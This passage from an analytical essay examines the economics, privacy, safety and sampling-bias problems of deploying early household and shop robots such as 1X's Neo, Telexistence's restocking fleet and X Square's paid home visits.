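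#### Neo's delayed arrival

1X combines early release of its Neo robot with some waiting. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company expected Neo to do most household tasks autonomously by 2026. In February 2026, Fortune wrote that the robot sometimes fell over and still needed a lot of human help. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* says that robots from the new factory were going to 1X's laboratory and internal home-testing program before any went to customers.

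By June 2026, 1X had 10,000 preorders for its Neo household robot and expected to make its first shipment later that year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for private customers. None of these reports confirms that a customer has received a Neo.

1X says that Neo works autonomously by default, but that owners can still schedule help from a remote operator when they need it. If 10,000 owners each booked two hours a week, 1X would need 500 full-time operators. At $20 an hour, each owner's sessions would cost the company about $173 a month, roughly a third of the $499 subscription. Paying operators $2 an hour would reduce that to $17, but the people looking into customers' homes would then be in poorer countries. Some customers might mind that more, and others might not mind at all.

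### Does deployment pay for its own data?

In principle, customers can cover the cost of collecting feedback that a laboratory would otherwise fund. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) compares this to Tesla, which collected driving data from customers who had paid for early access to an unfinished system. The article argues that a robot can learn to cope with the variety of real homes only by working in them.

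The revenues published so far are not encouraging. X Square charges 149 yuan for three hours, or about 50 yuan an hour. Two visits a day would bring in 298 yuan, barely more than the 281 yuan of daily depreciation estimated earlier for a Leju humanoid, and X Square also has to pay the housekeeper who comes along. The data may be worth more than the fee. Teleoperated data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour in China, so if each visit produced two usable hours, they would be worth 1,000 to 2,000 yuan at that price. But buyers pay that price for demonstrations, and X Square may not be able to sell recordings of a slow robot folding three pieces of clothing.

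Agility's revenue for six months would pay for about 5,800 hours of operator time at $30 an hour, enough to run fewer than six robots, each with its own operator, for 40 hours a week over that period.

Telexistence has a better chance of making the idea work, because shops pay for the restocking anyway. At full capacity, its 300 robots would produce up to 12,000 interventions a day, whereas Physical Intelligence's entire box experiment included 720 rollouts with an operator on hand. Many of the interventions presumably show the same few problems, such as a can that has toppled over, so later ones add much less information than early ones. The company is trying to broaden its data. Its partnership with the convenience-store chain Seven-Eleven to develop humanoids for shops includes building large datasets of robot operation.

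It is unclear whether the data has reduced the need for operators. A falling intervention rate would be the best evidence that it has, but the 2% and 4% figures may measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Telexistence could settle the question by publishing the number of interventions per 1,000 drinks each month.

Training pays for itself much faster in a large fleet. Suppose each robot does six tasks an hour, an operator takes three minutes to fix a failure, and training halves the failure rate from 20% to 10%. If the training takes 320 hours of robot and operator time, the most the box experiment would have needed for its rollouts, it costs $9,600 at $30 an hour. With 100 robots, the company would need three operators instead of six. At $20 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that saves $120,000 a year, so the training pays for itself in about a month. With three robots, like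 those at Agility's flagship customer, it saves $3,600 a year and takes almost three years to pay for itself. A company with few customers therefore has good reason to collect its feedback in a hall like Tutor's, or to depend on investors.

#### Privacy

Customers also give up some privacy. 1X makes camera access a condition of buying an early Neo, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, defends this condition, saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

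According to Компьютерра, an operator connects to Neo only with the owner's permission and at the scheduled time, a ring on the robot's head lights up during the session, and owners can blur people and close off private rooms. These restrictions seem sensible, but they also remove feedback. An owner who closes off the bathroom keeps Neo from learning to clean it, and blurring can make it harder to judge whether the robot moved too close to someone.

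Owners can also steer Neo themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality device, according to 1X's product page, as quoted by Token Runner. This would let a family demonstrate a chore without a stranger watching live, although 1X would still need the recording to train its policy. Few owners will want to demonstrate many chores, because they paid $20,000 to avoid housework.

#### Safety

If Neo did something harmful once in every 10,000 chores, it would still have a 97% chance of passing the 300-run test. At that rate, if 10,000 owners each gave their Neo ten chores a day, about ten harmful events would happen every day. People on call can prevent some of these, but only while they are watching. When an owner has to schedule an expert in advance, no expert is watching for the rest of the day.

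A company can make failures less harmful instead of less frequent. Neo weighs 66 pounds and has a soft body, and Børnich says it is light enough not to seriously hurt anyone if it falls. But it could still hurt someone by dropping a kettle or blocking a stairway. Failures in a shop cooler are much less serious, which probably matters as much to Telexistence's early release as its low intervention rate.

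#### Which homes accept a robot

Deployment data comes only from customers who consent. Fortune reported that 1X initially planned to exclude homes with young children from its early adopter program for safety reasons. The exclusion is sensible, but it would give the robot little practice with toys on the floor or a toddler holding on to its leg.

Suppose the robot succeeds at 90% of chores in homes without young children and 70% in homes with them, and a quarter of the eventual market has young children. The true average is 85%, but the company will measure 90% if it tests only in homes without young children. Collecting ten times as much data from those homes would make the company more certain of the wrong number. If it hires operators based on the 90% figure, it will have a third too few when it opens sales to families, because failures will rise from 10% to 15% of chores.

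Early buyers may also judge the robot differently from later ones. Someone who pays $20,000 for an unfinished machine is likely to be wealthy, enthusiastic about technology and tolerant of mistakes, and may mark a badly folded shirt as a success. People who dislike the robot will return it and stop giving feedback, so the average rating could rise even if the robot never improves.

A company could correct for some of this by recording what kind of home each rollout came from and giving more weight to the kinds it has too few of. Weighting can't help with kinds of home it has never entered, but the company could reach those by paying a varied sample of households to accept supervised visits. X Square's visits come close to this, since many families who would never spend $20,000 on a robot can afford 149 yuan. However, only families willing to let the company's cameras into their homes will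 book a visit.
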